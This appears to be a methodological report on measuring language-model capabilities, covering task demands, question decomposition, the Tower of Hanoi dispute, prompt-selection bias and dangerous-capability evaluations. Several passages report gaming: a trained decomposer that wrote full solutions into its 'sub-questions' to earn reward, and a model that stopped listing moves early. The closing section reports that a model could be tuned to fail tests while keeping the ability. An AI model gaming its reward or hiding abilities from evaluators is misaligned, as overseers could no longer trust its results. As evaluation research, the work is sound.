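Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Someone who can tell Ming vases from forgeries may still get one wrong in poor light. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) use this example in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* to argue that evaluators of AI often confuse competence and performance. The psychologist Chaz Firestone made a similar point in 2020 about comparisons between people and machines.

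On the masking view, sub-questions reveal an ability the model already has, because they leave its weights unchanged. A defender of this view can add that no test measures a model without outside help. The core of a language model only turns a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token. To produce an answer, it needs other software to convert the text into tokens and to use the scores to choose each next token. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that how each of these steps is done affects results.

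Developmental psychologists use the term "task demand" for a feature of a test that makes it harder for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Task demands can hide that ability, as when a young child understands a story but not the question about it. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied this idea to language models by testing the same ability in a more demanding and a less demanding way.

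In one comparison by Hu and Frank, the less demanding test checked whether a model gave a higher probability to "Rachelle had bought that chair" than to "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The more demanding test showed the model both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and asked for the number of the more grammatical one. A model might have learned that "that chairs" is unusual but be unable to connect that knowledge to the label "2". They also made similar comparisons for predicting the last word of a passage, completing patterns of digits, and solving puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In all four areas, models did worse on the more demanding test, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training.

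Guessing may explain some of this. For the digit patterns and the puzzles, the less demanding test only compared a few possible answers, so a model with no ability would sometimes choose correctly. But a guess had a 50% chance of being right on both grammar tests, and both word-prediction tests measured the probability of the same word. Task demands therefore explain those gaps better.

Hu and Frank describe a less demanding test as purer, though not necessarily easier. Using larger numbers makes an arithmetic test harder but still tests arithmetic, while putting the sums into stories also tests reading. By this standard, splitting a task makes the test purer only if it removes something the test wasn't meant to measure. ChatIE's single prompt required ChatGPT to keep track of long lists of relations and types while reading one sentence. If the test is meant to measure whether ChatGPT can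 recognise a stated fact, those lists are a task demand, and removing them is fair.

A low score can also mean that the model misunderstood the task. In an n-back test, which psychologists use to study memory, the participant says whether each item in a series matches the one n places earlier. GPT-3.5 did worse as n rose from two to three, and an earlier study took this as a sign of limited working memory. Hu and Lewis, in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, point out that such a result may instead occur because the model failed to understand the instructions.

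For reasons like these, *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) holds that a model has a capability if a prompt brings it out, but that one prompt's failure doesn't show the capability is missing, because another prompt might succeed. On the planning view, the point about failure is right, but success shows that the model has the capability only if the prompt did not supply it.

### The planning view

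In many tasks, the hard part is knowing what to do next. Someone who can add and subtract but never knows which one a word problem needs cannot solve word problems. A helper who named the operation each time would raise that person's score, but the person still couldn't solve the problems on their own.

An early experiment by Patel, Mishra and colleagues (2022), *Is a Question Decomposition Unit All We Need?*, came close to this situation. The researchers split 50 questions from each of eight datasets by hand, using their own intuition about what would make each one simpler. F1 rose by about 24% on average for GPT-3 and about 29% for RoBERTa, a much smaller model. By their own check, the sub-questions corrected more than 60% of the mistakes the models had made on the original questions.

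The largest gains came on maths, where the models had the most help. Suppose a problem says that Tom had 8 apples and gave away 3. In Patel and colleagues' format, the sub-questions would ask how many apples Tom had and how many he gave away, and a final line would have a calculator subtract one answer from the other. RoBERTa, which had been trained to answer questions by picking out a piece of the text, would find the 8 and the 3. A person would have chosen subtraction, and the calculator would produce the 5. The staged score therefore doesn't show that RoBERTa could solve word problems.

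When Patel and colleagues had GPT-3 write its own sub-questions on three of the datasets, it often chose the wrong arithmetic operation for the last step or wrote a series of sub-questions that made no sense. The people who wrote sub-questions for it had therefore contributed an ability that GPT-3 largely lacked. This shows that a model can carry out a plan it could not have made itself, although GPT-3 is long out of date and the result is weak evidence about current models.

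Harding and Sharadin also give the planning view some support. They suggest treating whatever stays fixed across all tests of a model as part of the model. When the surrounding software becomes complex, for example by chaining many calls, they think it makes sense to say that its designers have created a new model. They regard the model's boundary as largely conventional, to be drawn wherever it is most useful for evaluation. On that approach, stating clearly what was counted as the model matters more than strictly answering whether the model has the ability.

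### A test for whose work it is

So far, this report has defined a model's capability as its best score under any acceptable way of asking. Harding and Sharadin discuss a similar definition and find a gap in it. Suppose a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model has not done the addition. An evaluator who accepted such prompts could credit any model with any ability.

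They therefore also require the output to be an attempt at the task. On their account, a model can do a task if its attempts reliably succeed under some testing conditions. An output counts as an attempt if the best explanation for it is that the model is doing the task, whether or not the model has intentions. One way to check this is to change the input. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and should stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. The model that was told to output 57 fails this check because it still outputs 57 when the sum is 24 + 34.

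Changing a problem's numbers while keeping its sub-questions can separate the model's work from that of the person who wrote the sub-questions. In one problem, a shop sells 12 boxes of 8 pencils and then 5 loose pencils, and the question is how many pencils the shop sold. A person splits it into "How many pencils were in the boxes?" and "What is the total when you add the loose ones?" The right answer is 101. If the number of boxes changes to 14, the right answer becomes 117, and a model that reaches it with the same sub-questions has done the arithmetic itself.

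Suppose the problem changes so that a customer returns 5 of the boxed pencils instead. The right answer is 91, but a model that follows the old sub-questions will probably still add and get 101. The person would have to rewrite the second sub-question, so the person made the choice between adding and subtracting. A model that noticed the mismatch and subtracted would deserve credit for that choice too.

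Harding and Sharadin also distinguish what a model can do from what someone can do by using it. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model's help even if the model couldn't create it alone. A staged score with hand-written sub-questions measures a person and a model working together, so it is often good evidence of what people can do with the model, but weaker evidence of what the model would do without guidance.

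### From generic to item-specific help

Sub-questions differ in how much of the work they take over. The table runs roughly from the least help to the most.

| Help the model receives | Who plans each item | What the help can give away |
|---|---|---|
| A general instruction to work in steps | The model | Nothing specific to the task |
| A fixed template for every input | A person, once for all items | The method and the definitions |
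| Sub-questions that a model writes for each item | The model that writes them | Anything that model has worked out |
| Sub-questions that a person writes for each item | A person, every time | Which facts and operations this item needs |
| Sub-questions that include intermediate results | Whoever writes them | Part or all of the answer |

A fixed template, such as ChatIE's question for each relation, reveals less about the answer than sub-questions written for each item. If Y is the correct answer and T is a template that stays the same for every item, then

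I(Y; T) = 0.

A template that is the same for every item can raise the score by hinting at which answers are common or by explaining the method, but it can't show which answer belongs to which item. Sub-questions written for each item can also contain clues to that item's answer. For example, the person who wrote "add the loose ones" had probably already solved the problem, so the wording could give away part of the solution.

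Sub-questions can give away the answer even when a model writes them instead of a person. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, as a "decomposer" that splits maths problems into sub-questions. During training, another copy used the sub-questions to try to solve each problem several times. The decomposer received a reward if at least one attempt was correct and the decomposer's own output had the right format.

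Averaged over four maths benchmarks, the original model solved 38.2% of problems at least once in several attempts when given the trained decomposer's sub-questions, and 34.2% when given those of an untrained copy. The same model solved the problems in both cases, so the four-point gain came from the trained decomposer. Training can therefore improve the ability to make a plan separately from the ability to carry it out.

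A decomposer could also earn the reward by solving the problem itself and writing the solution into its "sub-questions". This happened in a variant that had no format check and rewarded accuracy on a single attempt. One problem described a class of 50 students, with 28 in a maths club, 21 in a science club and 6 in neither, and asked how many were in both. The variant's supposed sub-question was a complete worked solution ending with the correct answer, 5. The main version produced two vague questions about how to apply set theory.

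The main version's sub-questions probably didn't contain hidden solutions, because they averaged only 50 to 60 tokens per problem. Chen and colleagues also found no phrases such as "Answer:" in them, but this is a weaker check because a solution can state its result in other words. If a decomposer does include an answer in its sub-questions, it has worked out that answer itself, so the score still measures what the two models can do together, but no longer measures the ability of the model that answers last.

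### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In 2025, the puzzle became part of a dispute about whether reasoning models could really reason. Each side gave the models different help and asked for a different kind of answer.

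*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple study, tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The prompt gave the rules, a solved example with three disks, and the start and goal positions. The model had to write out every move in a single reply, without tools. Reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves, and their accuracy soon fell to near zero. These models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed.

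The researchers then put a solution algorithm into the prompt, so the models only had to follow it. Accuracy did not improve, and the models failed at about the same number of disks as before. Finding the method was therefore probably not the main obstacle. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble carrying out exact steps, and saw this as a limit on their reasoning.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the test measured how much text a model could output. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk solution but not for the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. Shojaee and colleagues removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks when they revised their paper.

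Lawsen acknowledges that the token limit cannot explain failures at eight disks. He suggests that models choose to stop early, and cites one that described the pattern and then said it would not list the rest. Stopping early probably explains some failures, but Shojaee and colleagues found that the first error usually came long before the end, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks.

Strict scoring is a more convincing explanation for much of the collapse. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. A model with an independent 99.3% chance of getting each move right would do about as well. That model would solve only 3% of nine-disk puzzles and 0.1% of ten-disk ones, so its accuracy would appear to collapse even though it was no worse at choosing a move.

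Shojaee and colleagues reject a related explanation, that random sampling causes the failures, because DeepSeek-R1 also failed at eight disks when they removed the randomness from its output. But a model can still make mistakes without randomness, and a longer solution still gives it more chances to make them. A constant error rate doesn't fully explain the failures either, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

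Lawsen also changed the form of the answer by asking models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials to give reliable figures, but the result is plausible because programs that solve this puzzle are common in textbooks and online.

For the same reason, Shojaee and colleagues say that letting models use code would reveal little about their reasoning. They compare it to letting students use software in an exam on integration. A model may well have memorised a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi. But Harding and Sharadin allow that a shortcut which works in every case can count as an ability, and a correct Hanoi program works for any number of disks. Writing one is good evidence that the model can state a method for solving the puzzle, though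 not that it could have invented one.

The two sides are therefore measuring different abilities. Writing out the moves is a fair test of whether a model can carry out hundreds of steps without a mistake, and having it write a program instead avoids that test. But if the ability is knowing how to solve the puzzle, writing out 255 moves is a task demand. Another of Lawsen's objections does not depend on which ability is meant. The original study had counted models as wrong on versions of a separate river-crossing puzzle that had no solution. The Apple researchers dropped those versions and noted that the models had already begun to fail on a solvable one that takes 11 moves.

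### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, reported a solution to the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning. Their system, MAKER, used separate calls for every move. Each prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a procedure for finding the next move:

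- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk.

In each call, the model applied this procedure and wrote down the move and the new position, which the program copied into the next prompt. The model never had to look more than one move ahead.

MAKER also used voting. For each move, it kept calling the model until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p on each call, its errors are independent and there is only one competing wrong answer, then the right answer wins with probability

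1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

where k is the required lead. Meyerson and colleagues put the error rate for replies of ordinary length at around one in a thousand. At that rate, separate calls without voting would solve the eight-disk puzzle about 77% of the time and the ten-disk one 36% of the time, and would have essentially no chance with 20 disks. With k = 3, the chance of a wrong move falls to about one in a billion, which gives a 99.9% chance of getting all 1,048,575 right.

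Real errors were not fully independent, and one move took 18 votes to settle. To reduce such cases, the program discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were more often wrong. In one very long reply, the model failed to apply the rule that a disk with another on top of it cannot move. It listed three moves as legal when only one was, and kept contradicting itself until it ran out of space.

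| Set-up | What the model received | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues, standard | Rules, three-disk example, start and goal | Find a method and write out every move | Failures begin at seven or eight disks |
| Shojaee and colleagues, with algorithm | The same, plus a method | Follow the method and write out every move | Failures begin at about the same size |
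| Lawsen | The puzzle's name and the number of disks | Write a program that prints the moves | Very high accuracy with 15 disks, in few trials |
| Meyerson and colleagues | Rules, method, previous move and current position | Work out one move and the new position | No errors with 20 disks, after voting |

The million-move result shows that GPT-4.1 mini can apply a stated rule to a stated position very reliably, and that a system built around the model can solve a puzzle far larger than those the models in the Apple study failed to solve. It does not show that GPT-4.1 mini can plan a solution, because the procedure was a fixed template that supplied the whole method, although it contained none of the million moves. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they deliberately separated execution, which they wanted to study, from what they call insight.

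Along with the method, MAKER gave the model a separate call for each move, a record of the current position, and voting. These three additions probably explain most of its success, since a method alone had made no difference in the Apple study. The comparison is loose, because the models were different and the methods may have been written differently. None of the additions brought in outside knowledge about the right move, since both the recorded position and the votes came from the model's own answers.

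The masking view is therefore reasonable here, at least for execution, and it might also be reasonable for planning. Meyerson and colleagues report that their procedure is the one language models most often suggest when they aren't given one. The researchers could have first asked GPT-4.1 mini for a procedure and then put its answer into every later prompt. They did not run the million-move test this way, but if they had and it had also succeeded, the plan would have been the model's as well.

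They came closer in a smaller experiment on multiplication. GPT-4.1 mini split each problem into two simpler ones, split those again where necessary, solved the pieces and combined the results, with votes at each stage. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers, well above the same model's accuracy in a single call. People designed the general procedure for splitting and voting, but the model worked out how to split each problem. It had very likely seen long multiplication many times in training, so splitting these problems is easier than splitting an unfamiliar task.

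## How to tell a weak model from a weak prompt

A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability, that the prompt fails to bring it out, or that something is wrong with the scoring. An evaluator can usually narrow this down by changing one part of the test at a time. Suppose a model does badly when one prompt asks it to list every job appointment in a business article. A sensible procedure is:

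1. Read a sample of the wrong answers, and count the replies that contain no usable answer.
2. Test each sub-skill alone, such as finding the people or matching a person to a company, and then test the combination.
3. Give the single prompt and the staged version the same definitions, examples and token budget.
4. Vary what each stage receives, for instance by adding the article to a stage that lacked it.
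5. Choose prompts on one set of articles and report scores on another.
6. Compare the ways of asking item by item with a paired test.

The pattern of results then suggests an explanation, though several causes can be present at once.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The score rises with a higher token limit or a different answer format | The test was cutting answers short or misreading them |
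| One sub-skill fails under several different wordings | The model is weak at that sub-skill |
| The single prompt works once it includes the definitions | The original prompt left out part of the task |
| The single prompt fails even with definitions and room to reason, but the staged version works | The model has trouble combining the sub-skills, or the sub-questions do some of the work |
| The staged version works only when later stages receive the article | An earlier stage was dropping information |

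### Replies without a usable answer

A reply that hits the token limit before giving an answer scores zero, just as a wrong answer does. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, counted these two failures separately for three Qwen and two DeepSeek models. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 of 450 Qwen replies to competition maths problems stopped before a final answer, compared with 5 of 300 DeepSeek replies. No replies to multiple-choice science questions did. An equal token limit can therefore handicap one model or task more than another. When Yang and Hou raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, the DeepSeek models finished all five incomplete answers and got three right.

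The scoring program also made mistakes. It put DeepSeek 7.9 points behind Qwen on the maths problems. Yang and Hou then had three other language models re-grade answers the program had not accepted, and DeepSeek came out 6.9 points ahead. They warn that the re-grading covered the two groups unequally, but this can't explain the reversal. Apart from the replies that had run out of space, the re-grading missed only four of Qwen's rejected replies, which could have added at most 0.9 points to Qwen's score.

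Changing the answer format can also reverse a result. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained open models to reason in Greek. All 12 trained versions they checked showed a deficit of 3.0 points on commonsense questions compared with the original model, which they took as a sign that training had made the models forget something. When they asked the same 300 questions again and requested only the letter of the answer, the deficit became an advantage of 1.7 points.

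A 1.7-point difference on 300 questions is only about five answers, so this is weak evidence that the trained models were better, but good evidence that the apparent loss depended on how the models had to answer. The letter-only format was no more neutral than the original one. On a logic task with three possible answers, it lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. Evaluators should therefore check a new format on a model they already know can do the task.

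An earlier version of the study's scoring program treated the last option mentioned in a reply as the answer. If a model answered correctly and then explained why the other options were wrong, the program could score one of those rejected options as its answer. On one set of questions, this produced a false difference of 29.8 points.

Leaving out badly formatted replies can make a model look better than it is. One of the trained models, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, scored 74.6% on maths, and about a third of its replies lacked the answer line that the prompt asked for. Among replies that had the line, it scored 92.2%. The higher score may be too high, because a model may be more likely to finish properly on easier problems. Asking again in a simpler format keeps every problem in the test.

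### Sub-skills and matched conditions

Testing the sub-skills separately lets the evaluator estimate what the combined score should be. If a model finds the person in 95% of appointments and, when given the person, names the right company 85% of the time, it should get about 81% of the pairs right. If it scores 78% with a single prompt, errors in the sub-skills explain most of its failures. If it scores 40%, either the model does much worse when it has to do both at once or the prompt is at fault. For tasks that depend on remembered facts, the double gate that Yu and colleagues used also checks that the model knows each fact under several wordings.

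The comparison is fair only if the conditions match. Kirouane and Petrocheilos at first found that a model scored 17.5 points lower on Greek questions than on English ones. This suggested that it reasoned worse in Greek, but the English questions were easier. When the researchers used the same questions and changed only the language of the reasoning, the difference shrank to 1.4 points, well within the noise.

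To match a staged prompt, a single prompt needs the same definitions and room for as much reasoning as all the stages combined. The two should also get equal effort in finding good wordings, which they did not in the ChatIE study. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) argues that the same caution applies when comparing models.

Varying the input can show whether a model struggles with the decision itself or with the amount of material. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested small models on routine decisions made by AI agents. In one task, the model had to pick the five most relevant entries from a conversation with 419 turns. Qwen3-1.7B found 12.5% of the relevant entries when given the full list and 44.3% when a keyword search first cut the list to 20. The other three Qwen models also improved with the shorter list.

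The long list was clearly part of the problem, but the search also contributed to the result. Choosing five of the 20 entries at random would have found about 15% of the relevant ones, while the search program's own top five contained 44.0%. Qwen3-1.7B therefore added almost nothing to the search, while Qwen3-4B improved on it slightly, at 48.6%. If the added material is text the model has already worked from, a placebo control like the one Bu and colleagues used can show whether its content or only its length matters.

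### The best of twenty prompts

Trying many prompts creates a problem of its own, because the best score will be partly luck. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 100 items, and each prompt has a true accuracy of exactly 60%. The standard error of each score, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 points.

The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The expected best score is therefore

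60 + 1.87 × 4.9 ≈ 69%.

If 20 prompts are equally good and each averages about 60%, the best of them may still score 69% on a particular test set by chance. An evaluator who reported that score would be claiming a nine-point gain over a typical prompt, but the winning prompt would average about 60% on new items.

The nine-point figure applies when the prompts succeed and fail independently. In practice, different prompts tend to get the same easy items right, which reduces the effect. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the expected best score would be about 66.5%. Using more items also reduces the effect. With 1,000 items and independent scores, the expected best score would be about 63%.

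*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that bias appears whenever someone compares several options on a set of labelled items and then reports the winner's score on those same items. The bias comes from the selection itself, so it affects the final score of a chosen prompt even though choosing a prompt doesn't train the model.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open models on maths and law questions. When the best prompt was picked and scored on the same questions, its score was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher on average, depending on the subject and the search method, than when it was picked on half of the questions and scored on the other half, over repeated splits. The paper itself reports a larger gap, of 1.0 to 3.1 points, but it compares the best prompt with a nearly equal mix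 of all the shortlisted prompts. Some of that gap may exist because the best prompt really is better than the mix.

Even a small bias matters if the claimed gain is also small. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, compared 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments with the prompt they had started from. They grouped the comments by the identity mentioned and scored each prompt on the group it handled worst. The best prompt gained 1.9 points. To estimate what luck alone would produce, they resampled the test items 4,000 times, shifted each prompt's average gain to zero, and recorded the largest gain each time. Those largest gains averaged 2.7 points, more than the best prompt had actually gained. On another task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, the best prompt gained 3.8 points, compared with 1.4 expected by chance, so that gain is probably real.

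Gains that survive this check may still be specific to one model. Four of Marchenko and Somov's prompts significantly improved Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on the group with the lowest initial accuracy. None of the four did so for GPT-4o mini or Qwen3-235B, and two made at least one of those models significantly worse.

### Fresh items and paired tests

The remedy is to keep some items out of prompt development and use them only for the final score. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guide from the international network of government evaluators, recommends three separate sets. Evaluators study two to five items closely to see how the model behaves, use 70–80% of the items to improve the prompts, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. NAAIMES presents these shares as a starting point and notes that the number of items matters more than the percentage.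 With only 100 items, the score on a final set of 25 would have a margin of error of about 19 points either way, which is too wide to confirm most gains.

Evaluators can also choose prompts more cautiously in the first place. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) describes ranking prompts by

average score − z × σ / √K,

where σ is the standard deviation of the prompt's scores over K runs and z sets the size of the penalty. With z = 1 and four runs, a prompt that averages 72% with a standard deviation of 8 points gets 68, while one that averages 70% with a standard deviation of 2 gets 69. The steadier prompt wins despite its lower average. This reduces the risk of picking a lucky prompt, but the winner still needs a test on fresh items.

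Once the prompts are final, the evaluator should run both on the same items and compare the results item by item. For example, on 200 fresh items, the model might answer 120 correctly (60%) with a single prompt and 134 (67%) with a staged version.

| | Staged right | Staged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Single right** | 106 | 14 |
| **Single wrong** | 28 | 52 |

McNemar's test uses only the 42 items on which one method succeeds and the other fails, because the other 158 don't help to decide which method is better. If the methods were equally good, each of the 42 would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 28 to 14 would occur about 4% of the time. Comparing 60% with 67% without pairing the items would give about 14%, because differences in difficulty between items would count as noise.

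Even paired comparisons can be inconclusive when few results change. When Yang and Hou raised DeepSeek's token limit, whether the reply ran out of space changed in only five cases, all in the same direction. Five coin tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time, so this result misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

Extraction tasks need a slightly different method because F1 is calculated over a whole set of documents. A program can draw a random sample of documents with replacement, recalculate both F1 scores on it, and repeat this several thousand times. The spread of the differences between the two scores shows how uncertain the gain is. The program should draw whole documents rather than individual facts, because several facts from the same article are not independent evidence.

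Neither method accounts for variation between training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model three times, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. An evaluator comparing two trained models needs several runs of each before attributing a gap this large to the training method.

### The AI Security Institute's protocol

The UK AI Security Institute has put many of these precautions into a checklist for its elicitation experiments. Its staff describe elicitation as part science and part craft, and say its methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks.

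For scientific rigour, researchers set an appropriate baseline, choose a type of analysis, and run a small pilot study. They also guard against data leakage, where information from the test items gets into the material used to improve the prompts, and consider whether the tuning and test items are of different kinds. To share knowledge within the institute, they report results in a common format and include failed experiments. The third aim is craftsmanship, so they fix severe failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help, including chain of thought.

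Reporting failed prompts keeps other teams from repeating them and helps readers estimate how much of the winning prompt's score is luck. A reader who sees only the winner can't tell whether it was the best of two or the best of 200. Planning the analysis in advance also makes it harder to explain away surprises. Marchenko and Somov wrote down 18 predictions before their follow-up experiments, and only five fully held.

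The checklist doesn't specify when an evaluator should stop searching. The institute treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms, so two careful teams could stop at different points and reach different conclusions about the same model.

### What successes and failures establish

Success is stronger evidence about a model's abilities than failure. If a model scores well above chance on new items, it has the ability under those conditions, which include any help in the prompt, such as hand-written sub-questions. Later failures with other prompts show that the ability depends on the prompt, but they don't overturn the earlier result.

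A failure rules out only the ways of asking that the evaluator tried. Hu and Ramachandran tested seven small models on four tasks with four wordings each, and none of the 112 combinations met the standard they had set. This is good evidence that those models are unreliable with ordinary prompts like these. The main tests were run with the Qwen models' reasoning mode off, so the result is little evidence of what those models could do with it on.

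Repeated failures can still make an ability less likely. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability and that, if it does, each new prompt has a 20% chance of revealing it. The chance that ten independent prompts would all miss a real ability is 0.8^10, or about 11%. After ten failures, the evaluator should put the chance that the model has the ability at

0.107 / (0.107 + 1) ≈ 10%.

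Ten variations on one sentence aren't ten independent attempts, though, and the 20% is a guess. If the ability appears only after further training, even a thousand failed prompts won't show whether the model could acquire it. Failures are most convincing as evidence of a weak model when the evaluator has tried very different approaches and the model also fails at the sub-skills when they are tested separately.

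### Information that the answer does not use

A model's internal states can contain information that is missing from its answers. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had small models grade written solutions to maths and science problems. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, supplied reference grades for qualities such as whether each step followed logically. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to predict those grades from the small models' internal states.

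The table shows F1 scores for Qwen3-1.7B on separating solutions with good logic from the rest. The last column shows the scores when the classifier was trained on the other set of problems.

| Problems | Prompted judgement | Classifier trained on the same set | Classifier trained on the other set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths) | 51.3 | 83.7 | 62.9 |
| GSM8K (primary-school maths) | 61.5 | 72.8 | 27.2 |

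The classifiers did much better than prompting on familiar problems. Li and colleagues conclude that a poor answer doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the knowledge. But the classifier trained on competition maths did far worse than prompting on primary-school maths, so it had probably learned features specific to its training problems. The primary-school test was also tiny, with about 26 solutions for the classifier trained on primary-school problems.

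As in the tests by Pecher and colleagues, the classifiers had learned from labelled examples, while the prompted models had only written instructions. Some of the gap could therefore come from the labels defining the task more clearly. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, when itself trained on the same kind of labels, had an F1 of only 45.3 on the logic of competition-maths solutions, compared with 78.8 for a classifier on its internal states.

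Decoding information from a model with a classifier doesn't show that the model can use that information, because the classifier does part of the calculation. For example, the text of a maths problem determines its answer, so a powerful enough classifier could learn to calculate the answer from the text, even though the text can't do maths. A simple classifier weakens this objection because it can't do much calculation of its own. Even so, the layers that produce the model's answer may never use the information that the classifier found. An evaluator who counts the classifier as part of the system can credit the ability to the two together, but not to the model alone.

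Showing that the model can use the information requires getting it into the model's output and testing the result on new items. A better prompt or further training might do this, but sometimes a much smaller change is enough. Hu and Ramachandran looked at the probabilities that their models assigned to each possible answer. Qwen3-0.6B almost always called a software tool, and correctly refrained from calling one on only 24.7% of the requests that no available tool could handle. Yet its probabilities distinguished these requests very well from those that a tool could handle. With an adjusted threshold for calling a tool, the Qwen models were right on 87% to 92% of the requests that no tool could handle, and still called a tool for at least 89% of the others.

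On another task, deciding whether to approve a computer command or refer it to a person, Qwen3-8B wrongly approved 46.3% of the commands it should have referred. Applying a threshold to its probabilities, chosen on separate items, cut this to 19.8%. Choosing the threshold on the test items themselves would have given 16.7%, which just meets the researchers' limit, but this is another case where reusing items makes a result look better than it is. Qwen3-0.6B's probabilities separated the two kinds of command hardly better than chance (AUROC 0.55). Adjusting the threshold could not have fixed this, and a different prompt would have had to change how the model judged the commands themselves.

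## Underestimating models in dangerous-capability evaluations

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help someone cause serious harm, for example by attacking computer systems or making a biological weapon. A low score on these dangerous-capability evaluations supports the argument that the model is safe to release. If the score is low only because the evaluators used a poor prompt, the developer may release a dangerous model without the protections it needs. A score that is too high usually leads to unnecessary delay or restrictions, which are harmful but easier to reverse.

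People may also find better ways to elicit a model's abilities after its developer has decided to release it. Evaluators have limited time with a model, while its users may go on experimenting for years. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can add safeguards in response to such a discovery, but one that has published the model's weights can't take them back.

METR (2024) advised evaluators to estimate what a model could do with a moderate amount of further work, even if they don't do all of that work themselves, because thieves or insiders might modify the model and users of a popular model will try many prompts. METR also pointed out that a developer could have adjusted a model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability.

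Average scores can also hide dangerous capabilities. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that finding the limit of what AI agents can do requires measuring their best performance, with enough resources to get past incidental failures. An agent that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts scores poorly on a benchmark, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. That is enough for someone who can recognise the successful attempt and loses little from the failed ones.

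Sub-questions raise a similar problem, because people who can't work out how to split a task can still reuse sub-questions others have published.

### Early estimates of the gap

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much developers and users could improve a finished model. They reviewed "post-training enhancements", such as better prompts, access to tools, further training on a small dataset, and scaffolding, which is software that organises a model's work. To compare gains on different benchmarks, they converted each one into a compute-equivalent gain:

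CEG = C′ / C

Here C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation needed to train a model that gets the same score without the enhancement. For example, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each primary-school maths problem, and a second model picked the best one. This beat a version with 175 billion parameters that answered once. Training the larger model took about 26 times as much computation, so the CEG was at least 26.

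Most of the enhancements had a CEG above 5, and some were above 20. Chain of thought exceeded 9 on many benchmarks. When an enhancement needed further training, that training typically used less than 1% of the original training computation, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computation for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000, amounts that many more people can afford than the full cost of training.

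These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' papers, whose benchmarks may have favoured the new techniques. A high CEG can also mean that extra training computation does little for the task being measured. One calculation gave a CEG of 1.2 million for competition maths, and Davidson and colleagues doubted such extreme results. Most enhancements also help only with certain tasks, while more training tends to help with nearly everything.

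In METR's experiment with GPT-4 agents, OpenAI's training added about 25 points, far more than METR's own improvements and comparable to the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. This gave some reason to think that the remaining gap might be modest. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model much more dangerous once its developer has trained it competently as an agent. But METR still expected substantial room for improvement, and it hadn't chosen its tasks to test dangerous abilities. Developers may have put less work into those abilities, which would leave more for others to bring out.

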